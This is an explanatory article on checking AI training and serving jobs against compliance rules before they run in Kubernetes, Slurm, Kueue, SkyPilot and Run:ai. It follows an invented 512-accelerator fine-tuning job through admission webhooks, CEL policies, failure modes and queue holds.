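# Policy-enforced scheduling for AI compute: checking jobs against compliance policies before they run

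## How an AI job gets permission to run

Policy-enforced scheduling means checking a computing job against written rules before it is given machines to run on. In AI, these jobs are mostly training runs, fine-tuning runs and the serving of finished models. The machines are expensive, so many teams or customers usually share them, and one piece of management software allocates them. That software already rejects or delays jobs, typically because the machines are busy or a team has used up its share. It can also check each job against a compliance policy, which is a rule drawn from law, contract or the operator's own commitments and written in a form that software can apply.

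An accelerator is a chip, usually a GPU, that does the heavy arithmetic of training or running AI models. A cluster is a set of machines on one fast network that an operator manages as a unit. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational study of model training, describes a cluster of 63 machines with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each, 504 in total. Its operators keep three machines as spares. During training, the machines exchange results at every step, so one slow machine stalls the whole run.

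A job (some systems call it a workload) is a program that a user submits to the cluster, along with a request for the resources to run it. Jobs that cannot start yet wait in a queue. A quota is the most resources that a team or customer may request at one time. The orchestrator is the software that accepts jobs, queues them, places them on machines and stops them.

Slurm and Kubernetes are the most important orchestrators for AI. Slurm comes from supercomputing. NVIDIA, which bought Slurm's main developer, SchedMD, in December 2025, says Slurm runs on more than half of the top 100 systems in the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Developers of large AI models use it too. Kubernetes grew out of Google's experience of running its own services. *Evaluating Kubernetes Performance for GenAI Inference* (Malleni, Sevilla and colleagues, 2026) points out that the default Kubernetes scheduler has no admission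 control for whole jobs and cannot make all the parts of a job start together. Operators therefore add software such as Kueue. According to its *Overview*, Kueue decides when a job should wait, when it may start and when it must give up its place.

### An example job and an example rule

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model, that is, train an existing model further on a narrower set of data. The job needs 512 accelerators, or 64 machines with eight accelerators each, for ten days. That comes to 122,880 accelerator-hours, which is large for a fine-tuning job. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 17,205 GPU-hours for all the supervised fine-tuning of one released model, excluding retries and discarded runs. The larger reinforcement-learning fine-tuning runs in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) each used 256 GPUs for 16 to 44 hours.

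In this invented but plausible example, the cluster's operator requires any job on more than 256 accelerators to include a time limit and the identifier of an approved plan. The plan describes what the company intends to train and why, and someone with authority has approved it. Software uses the identifier to look up the plan. A job on 512 accelerators could be an hour's test or a year's training, so the operator needs both the accelerator count and the time limit to calculate, before the job starts, the most computation it could use. Because the rule applies only above 256 accelerators, the reinforcement-learning runs at exactly 256 GPUs would need no plan.

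### From submission to the first machine

An engineer at the company writes a description of the job and sends it to the orchestrator. In Slurm, as SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide* shows, the description can be a script that sets the time limit in a line at the top. The job then goes through several separate checks, and it can pass one and fail another.

Authentication establishes who is making a request. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, a manual on access control from the US standards agency, distinguishes it from authorisation, the decision whether that person may access what they requested. Kubernetes authenticates first, returning error 401 if it cannot identify the user, then checks authorisation, returning 403 if the user lacks permission. An engineer from another team who has a valid login but no rights in this project passes authentication and fails authorisation.

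The orchestrator next decides whether the job may enter the system or start, before placing it on machines. This step is called admission. Kubernetes authorises a request based on the user's name, the action and the object the action affects. Admission modules can also read the request's contents, which show whether a job needs eight accelerators or 512. The example rule therefore belongs at admission, which refuses the job if the plan field is empty, even though the engineer is authorised to create jobs in the project. Approval from one authorisation module is enough for a request to proceed to admission, where any module can reject it. This suits an operator with a dozen compliance rules, who will want each rule to be able to block a job.

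*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the quota check as part of admission in Borg, the Google system that inspired Kubernetes. Borg immediately rejects any job that asks for more than the user's quota, which might be 20 TiB of memory until the end of July. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* describes similar behaviour. Exceeding the quota returns the same 403 code as a failed authorisation, so the user has to read the error message to find out which check failed. The quota check is separate from the compliance rule. A team with a quota of 1,000 accelerators and no plan passes the quota check but breaks the rule, while a team with an approved plan and a quota of 384 satisfies the rule but fails the quota check.

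Scheduling is the choice of when and on which machines an accepted job runs. Borg's scheduler finds the machines that could run a task, scores them, and picks one. An accepted job may still have to wait. Borg gives every user unlimited quota at the lowest priority, so it can admit a low-priority job that it has no room to run. The example job needs 64 machines at once, so if only 63 are free, it waits even though its plan is approved. Admission would refuse a job without a plan even if enough machines were free for the scheduler to place it immediately.

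These terms are not always used consistently. Kueue's *Concepts* notes that people sometimes call reserving quota "job scheduling", and warns against confusing it with placing work on machines. "Admission" is also ambiguous, since in Kubernetes it happens when a request arrives, before the system stores it, while in Kueue it happens when a waiting job is allowed to start. A job on a cluster that runs both goes through admission twice, and a compliance check can be done at either point because the job's program has not yet started.

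Once the scheduler has chosen the machines, they install the software and start the program. In Borg, the median time from submission to a running task was about 25 seconds, and package installation took about 80% of that. A one-minute policy check would more than triple the delay but would still be negligible compared with a ten-day run.

Runtime enforcement applies limits to a job while it runs. If the example job passes admission with a ten-day limit and is still running on the eleventh day, the orchestrator evicts it, which means stopping the job and taking back its resources. Orchestrators routinely evict jobs for reasons unrelated to compliance. Borg, for example, evicts low-priority tasks when a higher-priority one needs their machines. Runtime limits can't replace the admission check, because a job without an approved plan can run for ten days without exceeding its memory or time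 limits.

Auditors examine records after a job has run. Borg stores every job submission and detailed figures on resource use, and Kubernetes can keep a chronological record of who did what on the cluster. Suppose the example job carries a genuine plan identifier and stays within every limit, so it passes admission. A month later, when the model has already been trained, an auditor compares the records with the plan, finds that the company trained a different model, and fails the job.

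### Deciding and enforcing

Network engineers have long used "admission control" to mean checking whether a link has enough bandwidth left for one more connection. In *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control*, Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin (2000) argued that internet routers needed more than this capacity test, because network managers also had to consider who was asking, for which application, and at what time of day. Their framework adds a permission test, and a request can pass one test and fail the other. On an AI cluster, "admission" also covers both tests, so a report that a job "failed admission" doesn't show whether the cluster was full or the job broke a rule.

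The framework also supplied two terms that are still in use. The enforcement point is the place in the system where a job is let through, changed, held or refused. The decision point is the component that evaluates the policy and tells the enforcement point what to do. For the example job the exchange might go like this:

1. The job reaches the orchestrator's front end, which is the enforcement point.
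2. The enforcement point sends the decision point a query with the user's name, the accelerator count, the time limit and the plan identifier.
3. The decision point applies the rule. The count is above 256, so it looks the identifier up in the company's register of approved plans.
4. It returns an answer, and the enforcement point carries the answer out.

The decision point and the enforcement point can sit on the same machine. Separating them lets one decision point serve several clusters and lets compliance staff change a rule without modifying the orchestrator, but it also adds a failure mode. If the decision point does not respond, the enforcement point must either let jobs through (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed), and someone has to choose which beforehand.

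Yavatkar and colleagues also require the enforcement point to consult the decision point when a request arrives with no policy information, because otherwise a user could escape the policy by leaving the information out. In the example, a job with an empty plan field has to go through the same check as a job with a completed one. Their decision point may also send a message at any later time to change an earlier decision. If the company withdraws the plan on day four, such a message could lead to the job's eviction.

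The routers in that framework either accepted or denied a request, but an orchestrator can allow, change, hold or refuse a job. Changing a job means editing the request before admitting it. One Kubernetes admission controller fills in default resource values where the user gave none, then rejects any request that breaks the administrator's limits. An operator could use the same technique to add a missing time limit to the example job, but not a missing plan identifier, because the identifier stands for a person's approval.

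A held job stays in the system without running. Slurm shows it as "pending", and SchedMD's *Job Reason Codes* lists many possible causes, including a lack of free machines, a group that has reached its accelerator limit, a hold by an administrator, and a time limit longer than the queue permits. Several causes can apply at once, but Slurm displays only the one its latest scheduling attempt encountered. A user may therefore see a capacity problem without knowing that the job also has a permission problem.

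A setting often determines whether a job that fails a check is held or refused. Slurm can leave an over-limit job in the queue, but its DenyOnLimit flag makes it reject such jobs at submission (Smith, 2025, *Job remains "PENDING" with reason "QOSMaxGRESPerUser"*). In Kueue, the outcome depends on the kind of failure. A temporary problem, such as a shortage of cloud capacity, sends the job back to the queue for another try, while a permanent one deactivates the job until the user reactivates it (Kueue, *Admission*). For the example rule, a hold would suit a job whose plan is still under review, and a refusal would suit a job that has no plan.

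### What an operator may want to check

The example rule needs very little information. NIST sorts what a decision point may use into attributes of the person asking, attributes of the thing they ask for, and conditions of the environment such as time and location. An AI operator could have reason to draw on all of these:

- Some laws attach duties to training above a compute threshold, an amount of computation that they count in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the operator may want to stop a job that would cross it unnoticed.
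- Export controls, sanctions or a contract may bar certain customers from certain chips.
- A customer's contract may require that the job and its data stay in one country.
- The operator may accept only software and model weights of known provenance, for example those with an attestation, a signed statement about how someone made them.
- An AI developer may have promised, in its own safety rules, to complete certain tests before it trains a model any further.

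The job description includes the accelerator count and the requested time, and the operator has its own record of where the machines are located. The decision point depends on records from elsewhere or on the user's own declaration for the customer's real identity, the origin of the weights and the results of safety tests.

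## Checks at the moment a job is submitted

An operator can apply the example rule as soon as the engineer submits the job, before it joins a queue. Kubernetes and Slurm both support such a check, as do some of the tools that handle jobs before they reach either system. Refusing a job at this point wastes no machine time. But the check can use little information beyond the request itself, and it has no effect on work that reaches the machines by another route.

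### The path of a request through Kubernetes

Every request to a Kubernetes cluster goes to the API server, the program that acts as the cluster's front end. The engineer's request to create the fine-tuning job passes through these steps:

1. Authentication, then authorisation.
2. Changing checks: "mutating" admission controllers can edit the request, for example to add a time limit that the engineer left out.
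3. Validating checks: "validating" admission controllers can refuse the request but cannot edit it.
4. Storage: the API server writes the job to etcd, the database that holds the state of the cluster.
5. Scheduling.

Mutating checks run in no fixed order, and Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* warns that a later one can overwrite an earlier one's changes. One check could remove the time limit that another added, so the operator should test for the limit in the validating step, after all edits are complete.

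Kubernetes turns the job into pods, the units that it places on machines, and each pod has to fit on one machine. The example job becomes 64 pods with eight accelerators each, and every pod goes through admission as a separate request. A rule that inspects pods would never find more than eight accelerators at a time, so the rule has to inspect the job, which specifies both the number of pods and the accelerators in each. An engineer could still avoid the rule by creating the 64 pods directly, so the operator should also withhold permission to do that.

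For the scheduling step, Kubernetes 1.37 includes a beta feature that places either all the pods in a group or none of them (Kubernetes, 2026), which would keep the example job from starting on only 63 of its 64 machines.

Kubernetes applies admission control to requests that create, modify, delete or connect to something, but not to requests that only read. An operator who checks only creation would miss later changes, such as when a team serving a finished model on eight accelerators asks for 64 copies of it. That request is a modification, and it can go through a separate part of the object called the "scale" subresource. A webhook rule that uses an asterisk to match "all resources" would miss a request made this way, because the asterisk does not include subresources.

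### Outside webhooks and policies inside the API server

Operators have two main ways to add their own rules to the admission steps. The older one is a webhook, a call from the API server to a separate program that the operator runs. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the API server sends the program the user's name and groups, the action, the full new object and, for a modification, the existing object. The program must reply with whether to allow the request, and can include an error message for the user, a warning or, if the webhook is a mutating one, a list of edits. The API server is the enforcement point here, and the program is the decision point.

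The newer option is a policy that the API server evaluates itself. The operator writes the test in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions such as "no more than five copies", and stores it in the cluster. *KEP-3488* (2022), the Kubernetes design proposal for this feature, argues that webhooks are a burden to host and monitor, add a network trip to each request, and are less reliable than a check inside the API server. Policies that refuse requests have been stable since Kubernetes 1.30. Policies that edit requests became stable in version 1.36 (InfoQ, 2026), so an operator can now add a missing time limit without running a webhook.

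A policy has no effect until the operator creates a binding, an object that specifies where the policy applies and what happens when a request fails it. According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, the API server can refuse the request, warn the user or record the failure in the audit log. The operator could run the example rule in audit mode for a few weeks to learn how many jobs it would have refused, then set it to refuse them.

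**Delay.** A well-built webhook answers within milliseconds. The API server calls validating webhooks in parallel but mutating webhooks one after another, so the delays from mutating webhooks add up. The default timeout is ten seconds, so three unresponsive mutating webhooks could delay a request by 30 seconds. Operators can set the timeout between one and 30 seconds, so a check that takes a minute or waits for a manager to approve the plan cannot run as a webhook. Either the manager has to approve the plan before the engineer submits the job, or another component, such as Kueue, has to hold the job until the manager approves it.

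A webhook's program can look up anything its operator gives it access to, including the company's register of approved plans and the engineer's other jobs. A CEL policy can read the same request data as a webhook, along with the job's namespace (a named division of the cluster, often one per team) and any parameter objects stored in the cluster. It can also check whether the user has some other permission. It cannot contact outside systems, and this is not expected to change, according to KEP-3488.

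A CEL policy can therefore check whether a job asks for more than 256 accelerators and whether it includes a time limit and a plan identifier, but it cannot look up the identifier in the company's register. The operator could copy the list of approved plans into the cluster as a parameter object, but would have to keep the copy current. The policy also cannot add up the engineer's jobs, so two jobs of 256 accelerators each would both pass.

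The example rule probably works best with both kinds of check. A CEL policy refuses large jobs with an empty field, and a webhook looks up the identifiers of the remaining large jobs. The operator can attach a match condition, also written in CEL, so that the API server calls the webhook only for jobs above 256 accelerators and smaller jobs never wait for it. This fits Kubernetes' general advice to use CEL where possible and keep webhooks for complex logic or calls to other systems.

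A webhook that tracks usage needs more care. Suppose each plan has an allowance of accelerator-hours, and the webhook subtracts the example job's 122,880 hours when it approves the job. If another check then refuses the job, or the API server fails to store it, the plan loses hours that nobody used. Kubernetes requires webhooks with such side effects to have a separate process that regularly compares their records with what exists.

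### When the check does not answer

Each webhook has a failure policy that determines what the API server does if the webhook crashes, loses its network connection or takes too long. With "Fail", the default, the server refuses the request (the check fails closed), and with "Ignore" it lets the request through (the check fails open).

Failing open risks letting in a job that breaks the rule. The webhook does not check the requests it missed when it recovers, so a five-minute outage could admit a ten-day run with no approved plan. Someone could also disable the webhook deliberately, which Kubernetes (2022) gives as a reason to fail closed. The API server counts the requests it lets through when the webhook fails, so an operator who watches that count can search the records for large jobs admitted during the outage and stop them by hand.

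Failing closed can leave machines idle when the webhook is down. Programs that are already running continue, because admission applies only to new requests, but a long training job may depend on new requests too. If one of the example job's 64 machines breaks on day four, Kubernetes has to create a replacement pod. If the webhook covers pods, failing closed would block that pod during an outage, and the other 63 machines would stand idle, wasting 504 accelerator-hours for every hour of the outage. Cisco describes the same danger for pods that Kubernetes moves to another machine. If the webhook covers only jobs, the replacement pod gets through, and the outage delays only new large jobs. Many of those would have had to wait for machines anyway, so failing closed seems worthwhile for the example rule.

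A failing webhook can also block its own repair. If its program runs in the cluster whose pods it checks, the API server may refuse the new pod that would restart it. Two webhooks that check each other's pods can get stuck the same way if both fail at once. SysEleven, a company that runs Kubernetes clusters for customers, has seen failing webhook calls congest the API server until unrelated requests timed out, including attempts to fix the problem. As a precaution, operators usually exempt the webhook's own namespace and the system namespaces. But a large job in an exempt namespace would not be checked, so the operator has to restrict who can create anything there.

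An operator can choose a different failure policy for each webhook. Kubernetes guidance suggests that critical checks fail closed and less important ones fail open. *Admission Webhook Good Practices* similarly recommends that mutating webhooks fail open and a validating check test the final result. In the example, if the webhook that adds missing time limits goes down, jobs that already have a time limit still get in, but the validating check refuses large jobs without one. Some operators may also want a way to bypass a webhook in an emergency. One documented webhook configuration exempts users with a special "breakglass" permission, which a company could give to a few people on call.

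Failing closed is much safer with a CEL policy, because no network connection can break between the enforcement point and the decision point. The policy can still fail, for instance when an expression hits an error, and by default the API server then refuses the request. If someone deletes the list of approved plans, the outcome depends on the binding's "parameter not found" setting. With "Allow", every job passes the policy, even if the policy's own failure setting is "Fail". With "Deny", the failure setting applies, so an operator who wants the rule to fail closed needs both "Deny" and "Fail".

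Users will want to know whether a policy or an outage stopped their job. The API server counts rejections based on a webhook's decision separately from those caused by errors or timeouts. If rejections from errors or timeouts rise suddenly, the operator should repair the webhook, and users don't need to change their jobs.

### Protecting the checks themselves

Ordinary webhook configurations and CEL policies are stored in etcd as cluster objects, like the jobs they govern. This makes them easy to manage, but it also lets anyone with the right permission edit or delete them. A team lead with broad administrative rights could delete the binding, submit the example job and then restore the binding. The audit log might record all three actions, but it would not stop the job from running.

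Ordinary webhooks and policies cannot prevent changes to the admission configuration. Kubernetes exempts these changes because a faulty check could otherwise block its own removal and lock everyone out. A new cluster also starts without the checks and runs without them until someone creates them. According to Kubernetes, this gap can be significant when an operator restores a cluster from a backup or recovers from an etcd failure.

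Kubernetes 1.36, released in 2026, introduced a remedy called manifest-based admission control. Its developers wanted a way to say "these policies are always on, full stop." The feature was alpha (experimental and off by default) in that release and reached beta in version 1.37 on 26 August 2026. Under the plan in *KEP-5793*, the beta is on by default but does nothing until an operator supplies policy files. The plan requires feedback from at least two production users and at least two releases of stable use in production before the feature can become stable.

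The operator puts webhook configurations or CEL policies in files on the API server's disk and names the directory in the server's configuration. At startup, the API server reads and validates all the files before it accepts requests, and it does not start if any file is invalid. While running, it watches the directory for changes and also checks it once a minute in case it missed one. When files change, the server validates the new set and replaces the old set as a whole. If the new set has an error, the server logs it and keeps using the old set. The policies continue to work when etcd is unavailable, and nobody can delete them through the Kubernetes API.

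Policies on disk can also protect ordinary ones. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* includes a sample policy that blocks anyone from changing or deleting admission objects with a "protected" label. A faulty policy on disk can't lock the operator out, because the operator can correct the file. To protect the example rule, the operator should label both the policy and its binding, because the policy does nothing without the binding. The list of approved plans needs its own protection, because anyone who can edit it can in effect approve a plan.

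The files have to work before the rest of the cluster exists, which limits what they can contain:

- A policy on disk cannot use parameter objects, so it cannot read a list of approved plans stored in the cluster. The operator would have to write the identifiers into the file.
- A webhook configured on disk needs a fixed web address and cannot refer to a service inside the cluster. It also needs credentials that do not come from the cluster.
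- A binding can refer only to a policy in the same set of files.
- Users cannot list these policies through the Kubernetes API, which makes a refusal harder to explain.

This format suits the fixed parts of the example rule, which are the threshold of 256, the required time limit and the required plan identifier. The lookup can go through a webhook outside the cluster.

Large clusters often run several API servers, and each reads policy files only from its own disk. If an operator updates two servers out of three, a job that reaches the third is checked against the old rules. Each server publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of its current files, so the operator can compare them and find the server with outdated files. The feature also moves control to whoever can write to those disks, which is the infrastructure team in a company's own data centre and normally the cloud provider when it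 runs the API servers.

Users can sometimes avoid a check by changing a job's labels, because webhooks can select objects by label and users often label their own jobs. If a webhook skips any job labelled "test", an engineer can give the example job that label. Kubernetes therefore advises selecting by an object's labels only for checks that users may opt out of.

Someone with administrator access to the machines can bypass admission. Kubernetes allows "static" pods, which the software on a machine starts from a local file. The API server receives only a copy of the pod for its records, and changes to the copy do not affect the pod itself. A person who controlled all 64 machines could start the fine-tuning program on them this way.

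### Slurm's submission hook

Slurm's central controller, slurmctld, receives, queues and places jobs. There is no separate API server with a chain of admission steps. Operators add rules through a hook called job_submit, usually as a Lua script. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, the controller calls the hook for every submission, including batch scripts, interactive sessions and jobs sent through Slurm's web interface for programs. The hook can log the request, change it or reject it with an error message. Slurm also includes a plugin that rejects any job without a time limit. This covers part of the example rule, but it would also apply to small jobs.

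The hook receives only the values the user set, before Slurm fills in its defaults. Fields the user left out contain a placeholder. The script can therefore check whether an engineer chose a time limit or would get the default, but it has to test for the placeholder explicitly.

Counting accelerators takes more work because Slurm has separate fields for the number per job, per node, per socket and per task, and the script has to handle them all. A request for 512 might appear as "512 for the job" or as "eight per node" on 64 nodes. If the user gives eight per node but no node count, the total is not yet known, and the safest response is to reject the job and ask for the count. SchedMD's sample script does this for jobs that leave out the node count.

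The plan identifier could go in the job's free-text comment, which the script can read. A user may edit a job while it waits in the queue, so the operator has to check changes as well as submissions. Slurm calls a companion function, job_modify, when a user tries to change a job. If the operator leaves this function empty, an engineer could submit a job for eight accelerators and raise the request to 512 while the job waits.

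Speed matters more here than in Kubernetes because the controller holds internal locks while the script runs. These locks block most of its other work, and only one copy of the script can run at a time. If each lookup in the plan register took two seconds, 100 submissions would block most of the controller's other work for 200 seconds. SchedMD tells operators to make the script finish as quickly as possible. For the example rule, that means reading approved plans from a local file that another program keeps up to date.

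Slurm's controller tries to reload the script for each submission and uses the last working version if the file is damaged or missing. If the script is invalid at startup, the controller does not start, as with Kubernetes policies on disk. These safeguards do not cover a script that loads properly but cannot find its list of plans, so its author has to code whether to accept or reject jobs in that case. The script is in Slurm's configuration directory, so ordinary users cannot delete it with a Slurm command, but anyone who can write to that directory can change the rule.

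Slurm also has a user-side hook, cli_filter, which runs inside the submission commands before they contact the controller. It has access to every option and to the user's environment variables, whereas job_submit receives the environment only for batch scripts. Slow checks are also more acceptable in cli_filter because they delay only the person submitting the job. But users can switch it off by pointing the command at a different configuration file. SchedMD's *cli_filter Plugin API* says that operators must not rely on it for security and should back it up with job_submit. The two would work well together for the example rule. The filter could query the live plan register and alert the engineer at once if a plan has expired, while job_submit makes the binding decision from its local list.

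Neither hook controls what happens inside an allocation. Once Slurm has granted an interactive session on 512 accelerators, the engineer can start any program in it. The operator can check the session's size, duration and plan in advance, but the engineer may not have chosen the programs yet.

### Submission policies in SkyPilot and Run:ai

Many AI teams submit jobs through a tool that offers one interface to several clusters or clouds, rather than directly to Kubernetes or Slurm. The tool can apply its own rules. In SkyPilot, one such tool, an administrator writes an "admin policy" as a Python class. Before carrying out a request, SkyPilot passes it to the policy, which can return it unchanged, edit it, or reject it by raising an error. An administrator can chain several policies together.

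SkyPilot policies are written in Python, so a policy could query the plan register directly. The published example is a policy that requires clusters to shut down automatically when idle. It looks up the cluster's current state before deciding, which adds a few seconds to each affected request. An administrator can also host the policy as a remote service, but must then decide, as with a webhook, whether it should fail open or closed.

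The administrator can install a policy on SkyPilot's server, on the user's computer or on both. The policy receives the user's identity only on the server, so a policy that depends on who is submitting the job has to run there. Any policy that users might want to avoid also has to run on the server, because users control their own computers. Even then, an engineer with a separate login to the Kubernetes cluster can bypass SkyPilot and submit the job there.

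NVIDIA's Run:ai, which manages shared GPUs on Kubernetes clusters, covers more of the routes. NVIDIA's *Policies and Rules* says that its policies apply whether a job arrives through the web interface, the command line, the programming interface or a Kubernetes file. Administrators choose settings from a fixed structure without writing code. They can set rules, which are limits that users cannot override, such as a maximum number of GPUs, or defaults, which are suggested values that users can change. Enforcing the example's time limit would therefore require a rule.

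Run:ai administrators can set policies for a cluster, a department or a project. When strict rules on security or compute fields conflict, the cluster's rule takes precedence, so a project administrator cannot raise a cluster-wide limit on GPUs. The project's rule takes precedence for simple rules on other fields. If Run:ai treated the plan identifier as one of these other fields, a project administrator could replace the cluster's requirement with a weaker one.

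That hierarchy applies only to Run:ai's native job types. For other supported types, such as PyTorchJob, a common format for distributed training, administrators can set policies only project by project. A company with 40 projects would have to set the example rule 40 times, and again for each new project. An administrator also has to connect each newly registered job type to the policy engine before any policy can apply to it. Run:ai has separate scheduling rules that stop a job when it reaches a time limit, so the same product can check the example job at submission and end it after ten days.

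All of these checks run in complex software that has had security flaws, so they also depend on the operator installing fixes promptly. The table compares the checks assuming the software works as intended.

| Check | Information it can use | Who can change it | What does not pass through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes webhook | User's name and groups, the full request, and any outside records its program can reach | Anyone allowed to edit the webhook configuration, and whoever runs its program | Requests outside its matching rules, exempt namespaces, static pods |
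| CEL policy stored in the cluster | The same request data, the namespace, and parameter objects in the cluster | Anyone allowed to edit the policy, its binding or its parameters | Requests outside its matching rules, static pods |
| CEL policy on disk | Request data and values written into the file | Whoever can write to each API server's disk | Requests to an API server that lacks the file, static pods |
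| Slurm job_submit | Values the user set, and the controller's own data | Whoever can write to Slurm's configuration directory | Programs started inside an existing allocation |
| Slurm cli_filter | All command options and the user's environment | The administrator, though users can switch it off | Jobs sent through Slurm's web interface for programs, or with another configuration file |
| SkyPilot policy on the server | The full task, SkyPilot's settings, the user, and anything Python code can look up | Whoever administers the SkyPilot server | Jobs sent straight to a cluster or cloud |
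| Run:ai policy | The fields of the submitted job | Administrators of the cluster, department or project | Job types not connected to its policy engine |

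## Holding a queued job until its checks pass

A webhook cannot wait for a manager to review a training plan, so a job that needs this kind of check has to wait in a queue after submission. On Kubernetes clusters, Kueue can hold the job. It lets an operator attach checks to a queue and starts each job only after its checks pass.

### Quota first, then the checks

Kueue admits a job in two phases. It first looks for enough unused quota in the job's queue and reserves it. It then runs all the job's checks at the same time, so a two-minute customer lookup and a four-hour plan review take four hours in total. When every check has passed, Kueue admits the job and the Kubernetes scheduler places it on machines.

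Kueue's *KEP-993*, the original design document, gives two uses for these checks. The first is to make sure all of a job's machines are available before it starts. Reserving quota first makes sense here, because ordering 64 cloud machines for a job with no quota would be wasteful. The second is to admit jobs only while a team's weekly budget lasts.

A separate program, the check's controller, carries out each check and records the result as one of four states. Kueue's *Admission Check* describes what each state does:

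| State | Meaning | Effect on a waiting job | Effect on a running job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | The check has not finished | The job keeps its reserved quota and waits | The job continues |
| Ready | The check has passed | The job starts once all its other checks are Ready | The job continues |
| Retry | The check cannot pass at the moment | Kueue releases the quota and returns the job to the queue | Kueue evicts the job and returns it to the queue |
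| Rejected | The check will not pass in the near future | Kueue releases the quota and deactivates the job | Kueue evicts and deactivates the job |

A running job can have a Pending check if the operator adds the check to the queue after the job has started.

A controller that chooses Retry can also set a delay before the next attempt. According to Kueue's API reference, Kueue retries immediately if there is no delay, so a controller that never sets one could make a job retry continuously. The controller has to write the delay in the same update as the state, because Kueue may otherwise reset the check before the delay is written. Kueue also counts the retries, so a controller can wait longer after each one.

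### The example job under review

Kueue comes with only two AdmissionCheck controllers, according to its *Develop an AdmissionCheck Controller*. One asks the cluster's autoscaler for more machines, and the other sends jobs to other clusters. An operator who wants a plan-approval check has to write the controller for it. Suppose the operator has written it and attached the check to the queue that large jobs use.

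On Monday at 9:00, the engineer submits the fine-tuning job with the identifier of a plan still under review and a label that limits the run to 864,000 seconds (ten days). Kueue finds 512 unused accelerators in the queue's quota and reserves them. The controller looks up the plan, finds no decision yet, and leaves the check Pending. A manager approves the plan at 13:00. The controller changes the check to Ready, Kueue admits the job, and the program starts as soon as the machines are set up.

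On Thursday at 13:00, after the job has used about 36,900 accelerator-hours, the company withdraws its approval. The controller changes the check to Rejected. Kueue then evicts the job, releases its quota and deactivates it, so it cannot run again until someone reactivates it. If the company had just suspended the plan while it corrected a form, Retry would have been better, because the job would have returned to the queue by itself. Either way, the job loses any work done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model that training can resume from.

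The withdrawal takes effect only if the controller is still watching the register of plans. KEP-993 makes the controller responsible for monitoring conditions after it approves a job and failing the check if they change. If the controller crashes on Wednesday, the check presumably stays Ready and the job continues on Thursday. A crash would therefore keep waiting jobs on hold without stopping the ones already running. An operator who relies on withdrawals should monitor the controller as closely as the cluster.

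### Which jobs a check covers

A check applies only to jobs in a queue that lists it, so a user may be able to avoid it by submitting a job with no queue. Kueue's *Setup a Job Admission Policy* shows how to prevent this with a CEL policy that rejects jobs without a queue name. The sample policy covers two job types, in namespaces with a particular label. An operator with other job types would have to extend it.

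Some jobs in the right queue can also miss a check. Kueue sorts machines into "flavors", such as one for each model of GPU, and an operator can limit a check to certain flavors. If the plan-approval check applies only to the newest GPUs, a job on 512 older ones starts without it. If the operator lists no flavors, the check applies to the whole queue, but Kueue can still admit a job that has no assigned flavor before the check passes. The example job should not skip the check this way as long as the queue's quota covers accelerators, because Kueue then has to assign the job a flavor.

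Adding a check to a queue does not evict the jobs already running there. If the operator introduces plan approval on Tuesday, a ten-day job that started on Monday can finish without a plan.

If a queue lists a check that does not exist or that its controller has not marked active, Kueue makes the whole queue inactive. This is a safe default, but it also stops eight-accelerator jobs that need no plan. A separate queue for large jobs would limit the disruption, as long as a policy at submission sends every job above 256 accelerators there.

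Faults in Kueue itself have created further gaps:

- In multi-cluster setups, a job could start on another cluster before its remaining checks were Ready. Kueue's release notes list the repair in version 0.18.
- Kueue's notes for a release candidate of version 0.20 describe a fault that left a job marked as admitted even though one of its checks was Rejected.
- The same release candidate stops users from removing the queue label from certain running jobs, including those built on Ray, a framework for distributed programs. Such a job kept running but Kueue no longer managed it, so a later withdrawal of approval would probably not have reached it.

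These repairs are a good reason to test the check after every upgrade, for example by submitting a job whose plan the company has refused.

### What a reservation costs

While the manager reviews the plan, Kueue reserves quota for 512 accelerators even though the job isn't running. A four-hour review holds 2,048 accelerator-hours that no other job in Kueue can use, less than 2% of the 122,880 the job needs. But if the engineer submits the job on Friday at 17:00 and the manager approves it on Monday at 9:00, the hold comes to 32,768 accelerator-hours, more than a quarter of what the job needs.

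Holding the quota wastes money only if another job would have used it. On a busy cluster, the waste can be large. In *No Idle GPUs*, which describes the clusters where the company Runway trains video generation models, Kafonek and Dorsey (2026) estimate that 30 idle machines can waste tens of thousands of dollars a day. If the example's machines cost about the same, holding 64 of them for four hours would waste at least a few thousand dollars.

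Held jobs can also block other jobs, because Kueue lets jobs reserve quota only if their combined requests fit within it. In a queue with a quota of 1,024 accelerators, two jobs like the example fill the quota while they wait for approval. A third job then cannot reach its checks, even if the manager approved its plan last week. KEP-993 gives the case of a thousand jobs that fail their checks and keep the next one from being considered. It accepts this problem because the alternative was to switch large numbers of jobs back and forth.

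Kueue may even have to stop other jobs to reserve the quota. If the example job has a higher priority than the jobs using its quota, Kueue can preempt (evict) them. The original design let an operator postpone preemption until a check had passed, but Kueue's project page still lists delayed preemption for two-stage admission as a long-term goal. A job under review may therefore already have displaced work that could have run for another four hours.

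Under the original design, a job that has reserved quota but not started can also lose its reservation if a higher-priority job preempts it. Kueue then clears the preempted job's check results. The controller should therefore store the manager's decision in the register of plans, so that when the job next reserves quota, the controller can approve it at once instead of asking the manager again.

Returning Retry while the plan is under review, with a delay of, say, 30 minutes, can avoid long holds. Kueue then reserves the quota only for the few seconds each lookup takes. The job may start up to half an hour later than it could have, or later still if other jobs have taken the quota in the meantime. This works badly if each attempt preempts other jobs, because the example job could evict someone's work every half hour without ever starting.

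### Checking before the reservation

Kueue can also hold a job before it reserves quota. Kueue's *Labels and Annotations* describes an annotation, a piece of text attached to the job, that lists one or more named gates. The job cannot reserve quota until that list is empty. The feature is in beta and on by default. For the example job, a gate called "plan-approval" would avoid reserving 2,048 accelerator-hours of quota during a four-hour review.

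Users or software can add gates only when they create the job, and can only remove them afterwards. This has three consequences for the operator:

- The engineer might leave the gate out, so a changing check at submission should add it to every job above 256 accelerators.
- The engineer might delete the gate while the job waits, so a validating check should let only the approval software remove it.
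- Nobody can put the gate back, so it cannot stop a running job when the company withdraws its approval.

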